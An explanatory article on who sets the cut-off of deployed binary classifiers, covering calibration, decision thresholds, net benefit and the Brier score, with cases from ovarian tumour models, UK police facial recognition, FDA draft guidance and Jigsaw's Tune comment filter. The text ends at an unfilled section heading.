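# Letting individual users set error tradeoffs in deployed AI classifiers

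## What is an operating point, and who can set it?

A binary classifier is a program that sorts cases into two groups, such as malignant and benign tumours, or toxic and harmless comments. Most classifiers give each case a numerical score and flag every case whose score reaches a fixed cut-off. The scores of the two groups almost always overlap, so any cut-off produces some errors. Lowering it catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. A developer or an institution usually chooses the cut-off, but researchers have also studied letting each user choose their own, mostly in medical testing and in filters for toxic comments.

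### From a score to a decision

Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, shows how the two steps are separate. It weighs the features of a case x and returns a score s(x) between 0 and 1, usually read as the probability that the case is positive. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that logistic regression is therefore not, strictly speaking, a classifier. It becomes one when someone adds a rule that flags the case if s(x) ≥ c, where c is a cut-off.

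The rule for setting the cut-off can matter as much as the choice of model. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) compared two models on the same data by their expected loss, which weights errors by how bad each kind is and averages over a range of views about which is worse. With the cut-off fixed at 0.5, model A had an expected loss of 0.510 and model B had 0.375, so B was better. When the share of flagged cases was instead allowed to rise and fall with how serious a miss was relative to a false alarm, A's loss dropped to 0.188 and B's to 0.248, so A was better.

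Suppose that 1,000 people take a test for a disease and 100 of them have it. The prevalence, or share of people who are ill, is then 10%. The model gives each person a score, its estimate of the probability that they are ill. The table shows how many people fall under each of the four possible outcomes at two cut-offs.

| | Cut-off of 10% | Cut-off of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 290 | 150 |
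| True positives (ill and flagged) | 90 | 70 |
| False negatives (ill but missed) | 10 | 30 |
| False positives (well but flagged) | 200 | 80 |
| True negatives (well and not flagged) | 700 | 820 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 78% | 91% |

Sensitivity is the share of ill people the test flags (90 of 100 at the 10% cut-off). Specificity is the share of well people it does not flag (700 of 900 at the same cut-off). Subtracting each from 100% gives the two error rates, and that pair is the classifier's operating point. At the 10% cut-off, the test misses 10% of ill people and wrongly flags 22% of well people. Raising the cut-off to 30% makes it miss 30% of ill people but wrongly flag only 9% of well people.

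Raising the cut-off from 10% to 30% spares 120 well people a false alarm but misses 20 more people who are ill, so it avoids six false alarms for each extra missed case. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what follows from a flag and from a miss, and on how much a person minds each. The share of correct answers does not settle the question, because a rule that flagged nobody would find no cases and still be right about 90% of people. The test is right about 79% of people at the lower cut-off and 89% at the higher one.

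A flagged person's chance of being ill also depends on the disease's prevalence. At the 10% cut-off, 90 of the 290 flagged people (31%) are ill. If the error rates were the same in a group where only 10 people in 1,000 had the disease, the test would flag 9 ill people and 220 well ones, so about 4% of those flagged would be ill.

### When a score of 10% means 10%

A model is calibrated if about 20% of the people who score 20% turn out to be ill, and likewise for every other score. The invented figures are consistent with a calibrated model. Of the 140 people who score between 10% and 30%, 20 (14%) are ill, and of the 150 who score 30% or more, 47% are ill.

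Real models often fail to meet this standard. ADNEX estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use it to choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, tested it on 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At the commonly recommended cut-off of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumours, missed 20, and also flagged 164 women whose tumours were benign, which gives a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 64%. But its estimates were too low across almost the whole range, and the group had 23% more cancers than they implied.

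This is a problem for anyone who wants to choose their own cut-off. A woman who would want the bigger operation at a 10% risk of cancer might ask for a 10% cut-off, but that matches her preference only if a score of 10% means a 10% risk. In this group of patients, some women with ADNEX scores just under 10% would have had a risk above 10%. Recalibration, which adjusts the scores to match observed frequencies, can correct much of this, but someone has to check for the problem first.

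Some scores are not probabilities. Face-matching software, for example, scores how similar two faces are on a scale specific to each algorithm, so scores of 0.9 from two different products are not comparable. A user can still raise or lower the cut-off, but needs a table of error rates to know what effect that will have.

### What moving the cut-off can and cannot do

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the standard way to show this choice. It plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. In the invented example, one point on the curve pairs 90% sensitivity with a 22% false positive rate, and another pairs 70% with 9%. Changing the cut-off moves the operating point along the curve. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better model or better data.

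The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen well one. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect; for ADNEX it was 0.91. The area depends only on how the scores are ranked. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX score by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though every patient would then fall below any sensible cut-off for advanced surgery.

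Changing the cut-off therefore requires no retraining. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026), which presents a classifier for stigmatising Turkish text about stuttering, explains that the choice of cut-off alters the rule that turns a probability into a label but leaves the learned parameters as they are. One model can serve a thousand users, each with a different cut-off, as long as the system keeps the score after it assigns a label.

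Developers do not always give the cut-off much thought. Many systems use 0.5, which *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes as a convention with no clear principle behind it. The paper finds good grounds for 0.5 when the two errors do equal harm and the prediction model is correctly specified, but in medicine the harm is rarely equal. *TamilEOT* (2026), whose models judge whether a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking or only paused, reports that its developers kept 0.5 because the training code happened to use it. Raising the cut-off to 0.92 on the larger of the two models roughly halved the rate of wrongful interruptions and lowered accuracy from 86% to 82%. Some callers would surely accept that tradeoff, but the released default is still 0.5.

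Developers also can't determine the right cut-off from the data alone. In the stuttering study, the cut-off that maximised a standard accuracy measure on the validation data averaged 0.36 over 20 training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23. On new data, these cut-offs did no better on average than 0.5. Van Calster and colleagues object to choosing medical cut-offs by optimising a statistical measure, because doing so involves a hidden assumption about how bad each error is. They want the choice to be based on medical arguments, but those can support a wide range of cut-offs. Discussions about ADNEX with clinicians from different countries produced reasonable cut-offs from 5% to 40%.

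### Four levels of control

If the data do not fix the number, a person must, and there are four levels at which that can happen.

The developer can build the cut-off into the product. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR* (2026) describes software for public defibrillators that detects, during chest compressions, whether the patient's heart rhythm calls for a shock. The American Heart Association sets different requirements for sensitivity and specificity, and a cut-off of 0.5 did not meet them. The developers chose 0.70, giving up some sensitivity to reach the required specificity, and they intend each device to run at that single fixed operating point. It is hard to see who else could choose, since the bystander has no time to weigh the two errors and the patient is unconscious.

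An institution that buys a system can also set the cut-off for everyone who works there, and its reasons may have little to do with how harmful either error is. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) distinguishes cut-offs chosen to meet a predictive target, such as a minimum sensitivity, from cut-offs chosen to match the number of flagged cases to the institution's capacity. In the invented example, a clinic that can give follow-up scans to only 150 people would pick the 30% cut-off whatever its patients thought of the extra missed cases.

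The next level below the institution is the professional who operates the system. A surgeon who sees an ADNEX score of 15% can treat it as high or low, and two surgeons in the same hospital may well differ. The last level is the person who bears the errors, such as a patient who decides how much risk justifies an operation or a reader who decides how strictly a filter should hide comments.

Each level limits what the ones below it can adjust. If the developer's software shows a flag and hides the score, the hospital, the surgeon and the patient have nothing to adjust. If the score reaches the patient, all four can have a say in the operating point.

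### When the errors fall on someone else

In this debate, "the user" can mean the person who operates the classifier or the person it affects, and these are not always the same person. A reader who sets a comment filter too loosely sees the abuse themselves. An employer who screens job applications with a strict cut-off may occasionally lose a good hire, but the greater harm falls on the candidate, who doesn't get the job.

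UK police forces use an algorithm that compares a photograph of an unknown suspect with custody images in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the algorithm's results at five cut-offs, from a test against about 180,000 images.

| Cut-off | Right person missed, per 1,000 searches for someone in the database | False match returned, per 1,000 searches for someone not in it |
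|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

Lowering the match threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds the right person in fewer than one extra search in a hundred, but raises the false match rate twelvefold. Rates in real use may differ, since the actual database holds about 19 million images and crime scene photographs are often worse than those in the test. Still, when a false match occurs, someone whose custody photograph is on file may become a potential suspect, while the officer who runs the search loses some time.

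The choice of cut-off has already caused a dispute. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system produced more false matches for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. They ordered a higher cut-off, which greatly reduced the disparity but also cut the share of searches returning a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. The article gives no indication that anyone consulted the people in the database.

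The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) stresses that a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check every match, and that no match counts as evidence. Those checks probably catch many of the errors, but they do not change who chose the error rate. The question of who chooses also arises for live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Home Office has adopted a recommended cut-off of 0.64, but that forces can go lower without asking a judge. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out government plans, announced in November 2026, for a statute and an independent body with powers to enforce standards. That body could limit what institutions and operators choose.

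A patient who picks a cut-off for her own test and a police force that picks one for its searches are both users setting an error tradeoff, but an argument for letting the patient choose may not apply to the police. In principle, the developer, the institution, the professional or the affected person could set the cut-off, which leaves the question of who should.

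## Which deployed systems already let users change the setting?

Some systems already let a hospital, a clinician or a member of the public move the cut-off. They differ in who may move it, how far it can go, and whether that person can see the effect on the error rates. In medicine, the US regulator has drafted detailed advice on what manufacturers should disclose about such controls. A browser extension once gave readers a dial for toxic comments but very little information about its errors.

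### Adjustable medical devices

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft advice on what manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to sell a medical device that uses AI. Part of it covers devices with settings that users can change, such as the threshold at which an alert goes off. Its recommendations are not binding.

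The FDA wants the manufacturer to state who will configure the device, for example a clinician, an administrator or a patient, and what training that person needs. The manufacturer should also state whether a setting applies to one patient, one clinical site or a whole hospital network. This matters because a nurse cannot adjust a network-wide alert threshold, even if the nurse finds it too sensitive for one patient.

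Some devices offer several operating points that the manufacturer has predefined. The FDA recommends that the manufacturer describe how each one performs and explain how it chose them, given the device's medical purpose. The label should report performance at every operating point, with separate results for subgroups such as men and women, different age groups, and patients with mild and severe disease. An overall figure can hide large differences between subgroups. For example, if equal numbers of men and women are ill, a cut-off that misses 30% of ill people might miss 20% of the ill men and 40% of the ill women.

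The label should also explain when each setting is appropriate and how the person using the device can tell which one is active. The person who reads an alert is often not the one who configured it. If an administrator raised the cut-off to reduce false alarms, a doctor who doesn't know this may be too reassured when no alert appears.

All of this is easier to provide for a short menu of settings than for a slider. With ten subgroups, a device with three operating points needs 30 pairs of error rates, each with a margin of uncertainty, while a slider with 100 positions would need 1,000. The draft mentions ranges of operating points, so a manufacturer could perhaps test a slider at intervals and report how performance changes between them.

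Under the draft, patients and caregivers count as users if they operate the device, interpret its results or make decisions based on them. The manufacturer should then give them material on the device's risks and limitations, written for them at a suitable reading level. But the FDA does not recommend letting patients, or anyone else, change the cut-off. It leaves that decision to the manufacturer and asks the manufacturer to describe what it decides. It also warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. A company that wanted to offer a very strict or very loose setting might therefore have to justify that setting, even if the label gave its error rates in full.

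The advice was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had listed the final version in its second tier, and in April Michelle Tarver, the head of the agency's device centre, said the agency still planned to issue it (MedTech Dive, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has since made the final version a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October.

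### Switching settings without a new clearance

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to build in several operating points from the start. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so a company that changes its device later generally has to make a new submission.

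*Methods and Systems for Tuning a Static Model*, a patent application that the European Patent Office published in 2021, describes a way to adjust a medical imaging model without retraining it or triggering a new regulatory clearance. The model stays fixed but comes with a set of operating points. When someone asks to tune it, the software runs the model on a set of medical images and calculates its performance at each operating point. The user or the software can then select a point based on those results, and the system uses it for later images.

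A hospital could use this method to see error rates for its own patients and scanners, which may differ from those on the label. In the test of ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the scores were too low for the patients tested, and a local check can reveal such problems. But the hospital would need enough images with a known diagnosis. If its set included 100 ill patients and the model found 90 of them, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 95%, so the hospital might be unable to tell two neighbouring operating points apart.

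The method also seems better suited to institutions than to patients. A hospital can assemble a set of past images, but a patient who wants a different cut-off has only her own scan and must rely on error rates that someone else measured.

The United States granted a patent on the method in June 2024, but that does not show that any product uses it, or that the FDA would accept every switch between operating points without further review. Manufacturers can also ask the FDA to authorise later changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan that describes them. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it keeps to the plan.

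### A volume dial for toxic comments

The clearest example of a cut-off that ordinary users control is Tune, an experimental Chrome extension from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It worked on comments on YouTube, Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Disqus. Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, scored each comment, and Tune hid or showed the comment based on that score and the reader's setting on a "volume" dial. According to 9to5Google, the dial's levels ran from "hide it all" through "keep it quiet", "low", "medium", "loud" and "blaring" to a setting that showed everything.

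The reader could therefore choose any level from no comments at all to no filtering, but had no measure of the errors at each level. Jigsaw's *Tune (experimental)*, the extension's page in the Chrome Web Store, warns that the software misses some toxic comments and wrongly hides some harmless ones, but it gives no rates for either. In its *Parents' Guide to Tune*, Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for parents, found the dial easy to use but could not tell exactly what each level blocked, and suggested that people experiment.

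Finding the right setting by experimenting is hard because the filter hides one kind of error. A reader who loosens the filter sees more abuse and can judge whether it is too much, but one who tightens it can't easily tell how many of the missing comments were harmless. Readers who rely on experience alone may well end up with a stricter filter than they would want if they could see everything it removed.

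Tune could score only English comments, so its dial worked as an on-off switch for comments in other languages. Tune hid them all when the dial was below a certain level and showed them all when it was above that level.

Users could correct individual decisions by answering whether Tune should have hidden a comment. Jigsaw stored the answers to train future versions but did not link them to the user's identity. A correction might therefore improve the shared model, but it did not adapt Tune to that user's preferences. Jigsaw also advised that Tune was not a solution for direct targets of harassment, because seeing a threat can be vital to their safety.

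Tune hasn't had an update since December 2019, and it will soon lose Perspective, the service that supplies its scores. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will close after 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw won't directly help users move to another tool. The company attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone product of this kind.

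Most of Perspective's customers were publishers and platforms, which received the scores and chose how to use them. Someone reading the comments on a newspaper's website could influence that choice only if the newspaper allowed it. This is the usual arrangement when a company sells a classifier to developers. Tune was unusual because it gave readers the choice.

A personal setting that depends on someone else's model is also vulnerable to unannounced changes in that model. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found that research results had shifted when Jigsaw retrained the model without telling anyone. The same thing could happen to a reader. If the scores change and the dial stays where it was, the filter's error rates change too. The reader might notice a different mix of comments but would have no way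 of knowing why.

### Controls that British law will require

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 will require some of the largest platforms to let adults reduce their chance of encountering certain kinds of legal content, or get warnings about it. This content includes posts that promote eating disorders or abuse people for their race or religion. These "user empowerment" duties apply to Category 1 services, and SCL's *Ofcom publishes rules for categorised services under Online Safety Act* (2026) gives Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat as examples.

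The duties are not yet in force. Ofcom, the communications regulator, consulted on a draft code of practice from 10 July to 2 October 2026, in *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience*. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications opened consultation on Additional Duties Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the draft contains eight user empowerment measures. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes that Ofcom has promised the final version by mid-2027, and that the user empowerment duties will not apply until the code is ready. Some platforms may get more time, because Ofcom suspends a service's additional duties while the service appeals against its place on the register.

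Even then, users may not get to choose a cut-off. A platform could plausibly meet the basic duty with a switch that turns a filter on or off, while still deciding how many harmless posts the filter hides and how many harmful ones it lets through. Tune's dial gave readers some control over that tradeoff. Whether British users will get similar control depends on the final code and on what each platform builds.

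### Do users want to change the setting?

Few figures exist on how many people use such controls. Jigsaw's page for Tune showed 1,000 users in March 2025, a tiny fraction of the audiences of the sites it worked on. But the extension was experimental and had been neglected for five years, so the low number may be due more to the product than to a lack of interest in a dial. The figure also doesn't show how many users ever moved the dial from where they first set it.

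Better evidence comes from a small study of professionals who score sleep recordings. They go through a night's data and mark each arousal, a brief disruption of sleep that shows up in the patient's brain activity. The number of arousals per hour helps doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight scorers to mark arousals with and without suggestions from an AI model.

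The model gives each moment of the recording a confidence score, and the system suggests an arousal where the score reaches a cut-off. The researchers chose the cut-off that produced the best F2 score on the training data. F2 is an accuracy measure that penalises both missed and false events, but it gives a missed event four times the weight. They reasoned that a scorer can dismiss a false suggestion but may not notice a missed arousal.

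As a result, about one in three of the model's suggestions was wrong by the hospital's standard. In the full recordings of the four patients in the main part of the study, the model found 808 of the 962 arousals that the hospital's own staff had marked, and it also flagged 431 other moments.

In one version of the system, the scorers saw the confidence score plotted as a line over the course of the night, with the cut-off marked on the plot. They couldn't move the cut-off, but they could see how close each suggestion had come to falling below it. They rated the confidence display 8.5 out of 10 for helpfulness, among the highest ratings for any of the explanatory features.

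At the end, the researchers asked them about the cut-off. Three of the eight thought it was about right, four wanted it higher and one wanted it lower. But six of the eight opposed a slider that would let users adjust it, including at least three of the five who wanted a different cut-off.

The scorers who wanted a higher cut-off mostly talked about time. One complained that "too many false arousals" caused delays. Another preferred adding a few forgotten arousals by hand to deleting a lot of false ones. The researchers had assumed the opposite when they chose F2. These scorers found false suggestions a regular nuisance and trusted themselves to find what the model missed.

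They may have been wrong to do so. The table compares the scorers and the model with the hospital's annotations on two partial recordings with 160 marked arousals. The scorers first worked alone, then reviewed the same recordings with the model's suggestions.

| | Arousals found | Arousals missed | False marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scorer alone | 58 | 102 | 50 |
| Average scorer with the model | 88 | 72 | 66 |
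| Model alone | 130 | 30 | 80 |

By this standard, the scorers missed far more than the model did. But the standard is open to dispute, because experts often disagree about what counts as an arousal. Agreement among these annotators was only 0.11, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When the standard was a consensus of the annotators instead, help from the model brought no measurable gain.

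The scorers' wish for a higher cut-off is therefore hard to interpret, because it may partly reflect a disagreement about which cases are errors rather than a preference about errors. Working alone, they marked an average of 108 arousals where the model flagged 210. A scorer with a strict definition of an arousal will see many of the model's suggestions as false, including some that the hospital would accept. A higher cut-off would remove some of these suggestions, but it would not make the model follow the scorer's definition.

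The effect of a slider would also depend on how each person worked. In one session, a scorer looked only at the moments the model had suggested and accepted nearly all of them, so the cut-off largely determined how many arousals went into the patient's results. If a scorer checks the whole recording and rejects suggestions freely, the cut-off mainly determines how long the job takes.

Eight people are too few to establish what sleep scorers in general want. Even in a random sample, six out of eight opposing a slider would be compatible with anywhere from about 35% to 97% of all scorers opposing it. This sample was not random, because many of the experts the researchers approached declined, mostly for fear of losing their jobs to AI or giving away their expertise. Those who took part spent about five and a half hours on the study and gave their opinion of a slider they had never used. All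 eight were operators, and their complaints were about their own workload. A patient who risks a wrong diagnosis might weigh a missed arousal quite differently.

Kraft and colleagues suggest that future versions could offer two or three vetted presets instead of a free slider. They also propose moving the shared setting closer to one that counts both errors equally. Presets would fit well with the FDA's draft advice, because a manufacturer can test three settings on every important subgroup and print the results on the label. A scorer who wanted fewer false suggestions could then choose a stricter preset and know roughly how many arousals it would miss. But the system would still have to start on one of the presets, and scorers as reluctant as these might never switch.

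## How does a threshold express the weight a person gives each error?

A label shows each preset's error rates, but to choose a preset, a user also needs to decide how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Decision theory expresses this comparison as the threshold probability t, the probability of illness at which a person is indifferent between acting and not acting. A patient whose t is 10% would have an operation if her risk of illness were 11% but not if it were 9%.

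### From four outcomes to one number

The standard derivation comes from Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which uses thresholds to work out when a doctor should treat at once, test first or do neither. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the algebra for the simplest case, where no further test is available.

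A patient may be ill or well and may or may not have the operation, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows invented utilities, which are scores for how good each outcome would be, for two patients, Ana and Ruth. They differ only in how much they mind the operation. Ruth scores both outcomes with the operation 10 points lower than Ana does.

| | Ana | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Well, no operation | 100 | 100 |
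| Well, needless operation | 95 | 85 |
| Ill, has the operation | 75 | 65 |
| Ill, no operation | 30 | 30 |
| Harm of acting needlessly (H) | 5 | 15 |
| Benefit of acting when needed (B) | 45 | 35 |
| Threshold probability (t) | 10% | 30% |

If Ana's probability of being ill is p, the operation has an expected utility of 75p + 95(1 − p), and doing without it has an expected utility of 30p + 100(1 − p). Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves 45p − 5(1 − p). The 45 is B, what she gains from the operation if she is ill, and the 5 is H, what she loses from it if she is well. She should therefore have the operation when pB is greater than (1 − p)H. The two sides are equal when p/(1 − p) = H/B, which gives the threshold:

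t = H / (H + B)

Ana's threshold is 5/50, or 10%. At a risk of 20%, the operation scores 91 and no operation scores 86, so she should have it. At 5%, the scores are 94 and 96.5, so she should not. Ruth's threshold is 15/50, or 30%.

The same formula gives the harm ratio, B/H = (1 − t)/t, which is the number of false positives a person counts as equal to one false negative. Ana's threshold of 10% means she would accept nine needless operations to avoid one missed case, while Ruth's 30% means she would accept only about 2.3. A person who sets a threshold of 50% counts the two errors as equal.

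The ratio changes quickly at low thresholds. Raising the threshold from 5% to 10% cuts the ratio from 19 to 9, while raising it from 45% to 50% cuts the ratio only from 1.2 to 1. On a slider marked in equal steps of probability, a small movement near the bottom therefore represents a much larger change of view than the same movement near the middle.

### The threshold depends on the treatment too

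A person's threshold depends on both their values and the treatment's effects. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking at a heart attack risk of 10% or more, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%.

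Djulbegovic and colleagues add the patient's values to this calculation by multiplying the risk of the side effect by how bad the patient thinks it is compared with the disease. A patient who thinks the side effect is twice as bad as a heart attack would have a threshold of 10% for the better drug. A patient who thinks the two are equally bad would have the same threshold for the weaker drug. A system that stored "10%" as a user's preference could not tell these two people apart, and would give at least one of them the wrong setting when the treatment changed.

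The derivation also assumes that the utilities don't depend on p. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. The risk of a clot then enters the calculation twice, once as the probability of disease and again in the value of the outcomes. They instead treat the underlying condition as certain and set a threshold for the risk of the event. This threshold is never higher than the classic one, so a user needs to know whether a score of 10% refers to having a disease now or to suffering an event later.

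### Net benefit and the decision curve

The threshold also provides a way to grade a classifier from one person's point of view. Net benefit counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, after weighting each false positive by t/(1 − t). The result is then divided by the number of people tested:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / people tested

In the running example, the 10% cut-off gives 90 true positives and 200 false positives per 1,000 people. Ana counts each false positive as a ninth of a true positive, so she subtracts 22 from 90 and gets 68 per 1,000, or 0.068. For her, the test is as good as one that finds 68 ill people with no false positives. The 30% cut-off finds 70 ill people with 80 false positives, which gives her 0.061. Ruth counts each false positive as three sevenths of a true positive, so she gets 0.004 from the 10% cut-off and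 0.036 from the 30% one.

| Threshold probability | Harm ratio | 10% cut-off | 30% cut-off | Act on everyone | Act on no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% (Ana) | 9 | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.040 | 0.050 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 30% (Ruth) | 2.3 | 0.004 | 0.036 | −0.286 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.110 | −0.010 | −0.800 | 0 |

The higher cut-off avoids six false alarms for each extra miss. Ana would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss, so she keeps the lower cut-off. Ruth would accept only 2.3, so she chooses the higher one. The two cut-offs are equally good for someone who considers a miss six times as harmful as a false alarm, a harm ratio that corresponds to a threshold of about 14%.

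A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, t. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced it as a way to account for the consequences of errors using only the data on which researchers test a model. For each value of t, the analyst uses t as the cut-off, counts the true and false positives, and calculates the net benefit. In the running example, the model's curve passes through 0.068 at a threshold of 10% and 0.036 at 30%.

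The plot normally includes two other lines, one for acting on no one and one for acting on everyone. The first stays at a net benefit of zero. The second starts at the prevalence when t is zero and falls as t rises, crossing zero where t equals the prevalence. Comparing the model with these lines shows where using it is worse than having no model. Someone with a very low threshold may do better to have the operation without a test, and someone with a very high threshold may do better to refuse it whatever the result.

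### Two ways to read the curve

Researchers use the curve to decide whether a model is worth using. They agree on a range of reasonable thresholds, then check whether the model has the highest net benefit across that range. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) did this with data on 740 men whose blood tests had led doctors to recommend a prostate biopsy. Biopsies found cancer in 192 of them. Using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy did better than biopsying everyone at thresholds of about 10% or more, and better than biopsying no one at thresholds up to about 90%. The researchers suggested that most men's thresholds would lie between 10% and 40%, so the model would help men in that range however they weighed the two errors.

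By contrast, *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison in which neither of two other prostate cancer models did better than giving everyone a biopsy unless the threshold was above 30%. Few men would require a cancer risk that high before having a biopsy.

The other way to read the curve is to find one's own threshold on the horizontal axis and see which option is highest there. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) describes clinicians and patients choosing between models this way. When the curves cross, this method gives a different answer from the researchers' reading. In the main example in the 2019 guide, a model has the highest net benefit at most thresholds, but men with a threshold below 2% or 3% do slightly better with an immediate biopsy. A researcher can set those men aside, because so low a threshold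 is hard to justify for a painful procedure that can cause sepsis. A man who does have a threshold that low would learn from the curve that he should skip the model and have the biopsy.

Vickers and colleagues reject this use. They describe the decision curve as a research tool with no more direct role in the clinic than the p value from a drug trial. They are right about patients who already have a score. Once Ana knows that her risk is 15%, she only has to compare it with her threshold of 10%, and the curve adds nothing. But it could help her earlier, when she is deciding whether to take the test or which of two tests to take.

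Even then, the curve shows an average for the people in the study, assuming they all shared Ana's threshold. It is a good guide for her only if her chance of being ill before the test is similar to theirs and the scores are accurate for people like her. It also counts every missed case as equally bad and leaves out the burden of the test itself, unless the analyst subtracts something for it. An average may be more suitable for a comment filter, because its user faces the same choice thousands of times and the average over many comments comes close to what that user will experience.

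Using the net benefit curve to choose a threshold is a mistake that Vickers and colleagues call frequent and fundamental. Net benefit is measured in true positives, and false positives count for less as the threshold falls, so a well-calibrated model always has its highest net benefit at the lowest thresholds. A user who moved a slider to the peak of the curve would flag nearly everyone, however much they wanted to avoid false alarms.

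### What the usual measures assume about users

Most machine learning research does not evaluate classifiers this way. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At the two conferences outside healthcare, more than half the papers on binary classifiers reported accuracy, the share of correct answers. Accuracy ranks classifiers in the same order as net benefit at a threshold of 50%, so it suits a user who thinks the two errors are equally bad. In the running example, it favours the 30% cut-off, which is the wrong choice for Ana.

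The area under the ROC curve was the favoured measure at the health conference. It can also be read as an average over many thresholds, but the model's own scores determine how much each threshold counts. Flores and colleagues note that the weight given to a missed cancer therefore depends on the model.

They recommend the Brier score for cases where users' thresholds vary, although fewer than 15% of the papers used it or a similar measure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with illness counted as 1 and health as 0. It has a close link to net benefit. At any threshold, the cost of a classifier's errors can be written as

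cost = (t × false positives + (1 − t) × false negatives) / people tested

and net benefit equals the prevalence minus this cost divided by (1 − t). At a single threshold, the two measures therefore always prefer the same model. The Brier score is twice the average of this cost over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. (The main theorem in the paper leaves out the doubling, but the proof in its appendix includes it.) Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, reach the same result by plotting the doubled cost against the threshold and taking the area under the curve.

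The Brier score describes how well a model would serve a population whose thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. No real population is like that, and Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) show in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that the score can be very misleading. They imagine a disease that is fatal if missed but easy to cure, with a prevalence of 20%. One test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and the other has these figures reversed. At a threshold of 5%, the more sensitive test has the higher net benefit, 0.169 against 0.098. But the other test has a much better Brier score, 0.14 against 0.41 (lower is better).

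Flores and colleagues answer this objection by averaging only over thresholds that people might plausibly hold. Their bounded version of the Brier score moves predicted probabilities outside that range to its nearest end, because differences outside the range cannot change anyone's decision. They tested it on models that predict breast cancer. Guidelines disagree on the threshold for preventive treatment with the drug tamoxifen, recommending values from 1.66% to 3%. A model tuned to work well at around 2% had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four they compared, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the others. Within the range of recommended thresholds, however, its weighted error was about 18% lower than that of any other model. A developer who planned to let patients choose within that range and relied on the ordinary score could therefore pick the wrong model.

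Averaging also requires deciding how to compare users. Ana's best net benefit is 0.068 and Ruth's is 0.036, but these figures are in different units, because finding a case is worth 45 points of utility to Ana and only 35 to Ruth, who minds the operation more even when she needs it. In utility, the test is worth 3.05 points to Ana and 1.25 to Ruth, a larger ratio than the one between their net benefits. The cost formula behind the Brier score handles this case correctly because it assumes that H and B add up to the same total for everyone, and that total is 50 for both women.

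That assumption often fails too. Millard and colleagues discuss prostate screening, where older men have fewer years of life to gain from finding a cancer and a higher risk of complications from a biopsy. Both differences raise the threshold, but H need not rise by exactly as much as B falls. Anyone who adds up benefits across users has to work out H and B for the case at hand.

### When a setting of 10% does not mean 10%

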